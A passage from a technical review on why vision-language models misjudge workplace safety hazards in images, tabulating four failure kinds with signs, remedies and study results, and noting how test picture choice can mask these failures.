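The right remedy depends on where the failure arises. The table lists four kinds of failure, with a sign of each and the remedy these studies support best.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder does not provide the evidence in a usable form | The model also fails when asked directly, and a larger language model does not help | Train the encoder on such pictures | Li and colleagues: hidden words read rose from 0.5 to 89.3 per cent |
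| The model recognises the hazard but does not connect it with the request | It answers the perception question correctly and still gives the wrong verdict | Strengthen attention from the request to the relevant image tokens | Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues: 32 of 59 missed hazards recovered |
| The expectation of danger outweighs the worker's position | The warning remains when the worker moves away | Make the verdict depend on a separate estimate of position | Zhou: specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.36 at equal sensitivity |
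| The model confuses oddness with danger | It warns about harmless things that are out of place | Define both terms and ask about them separately | Indukuri and colleagues: better accuracy on 200 pictures |

The wrong remedy can waste effort or make things worse. A better encoder would do little for the cracked helmet if the model can already recognise the crack when asked. If V(I) has lost the information about a cable, no change to the language model's attention can recover it. Lowering the threshold for a warning would catch some of the missed hazards in SSU-Bench, but on Zhou's building sites it would raise a false-alarm rate that is already at least 74 per cent.

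Several of these remedies require access to the model's weights. Someone who uses a model over the internet can still ask a perception question before asking for a verdict, have the model describe the layout of the scene, or submit an enlarged part of the picture. A separate program could also locate workers and machines and measure the distance between them, to confirm or correct the model's warning. Zhou recommends such combinations, as well as training on pictures that show workers and machines together both safely and unsafely, but the study did not test either proposal.

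Whether a test reveals these failures depends on its pictures. On unedited photographs, Qwen was right about only eight of the 70 safe scenes that contained both a worker and an excavator. It answered "HAZARD" for 2 per cent of the photographs with a worker but no excavator and 98 per cent of those with a worker close to one, so a test with only these two kinds would suggest that it understands the danger almost perfectly.
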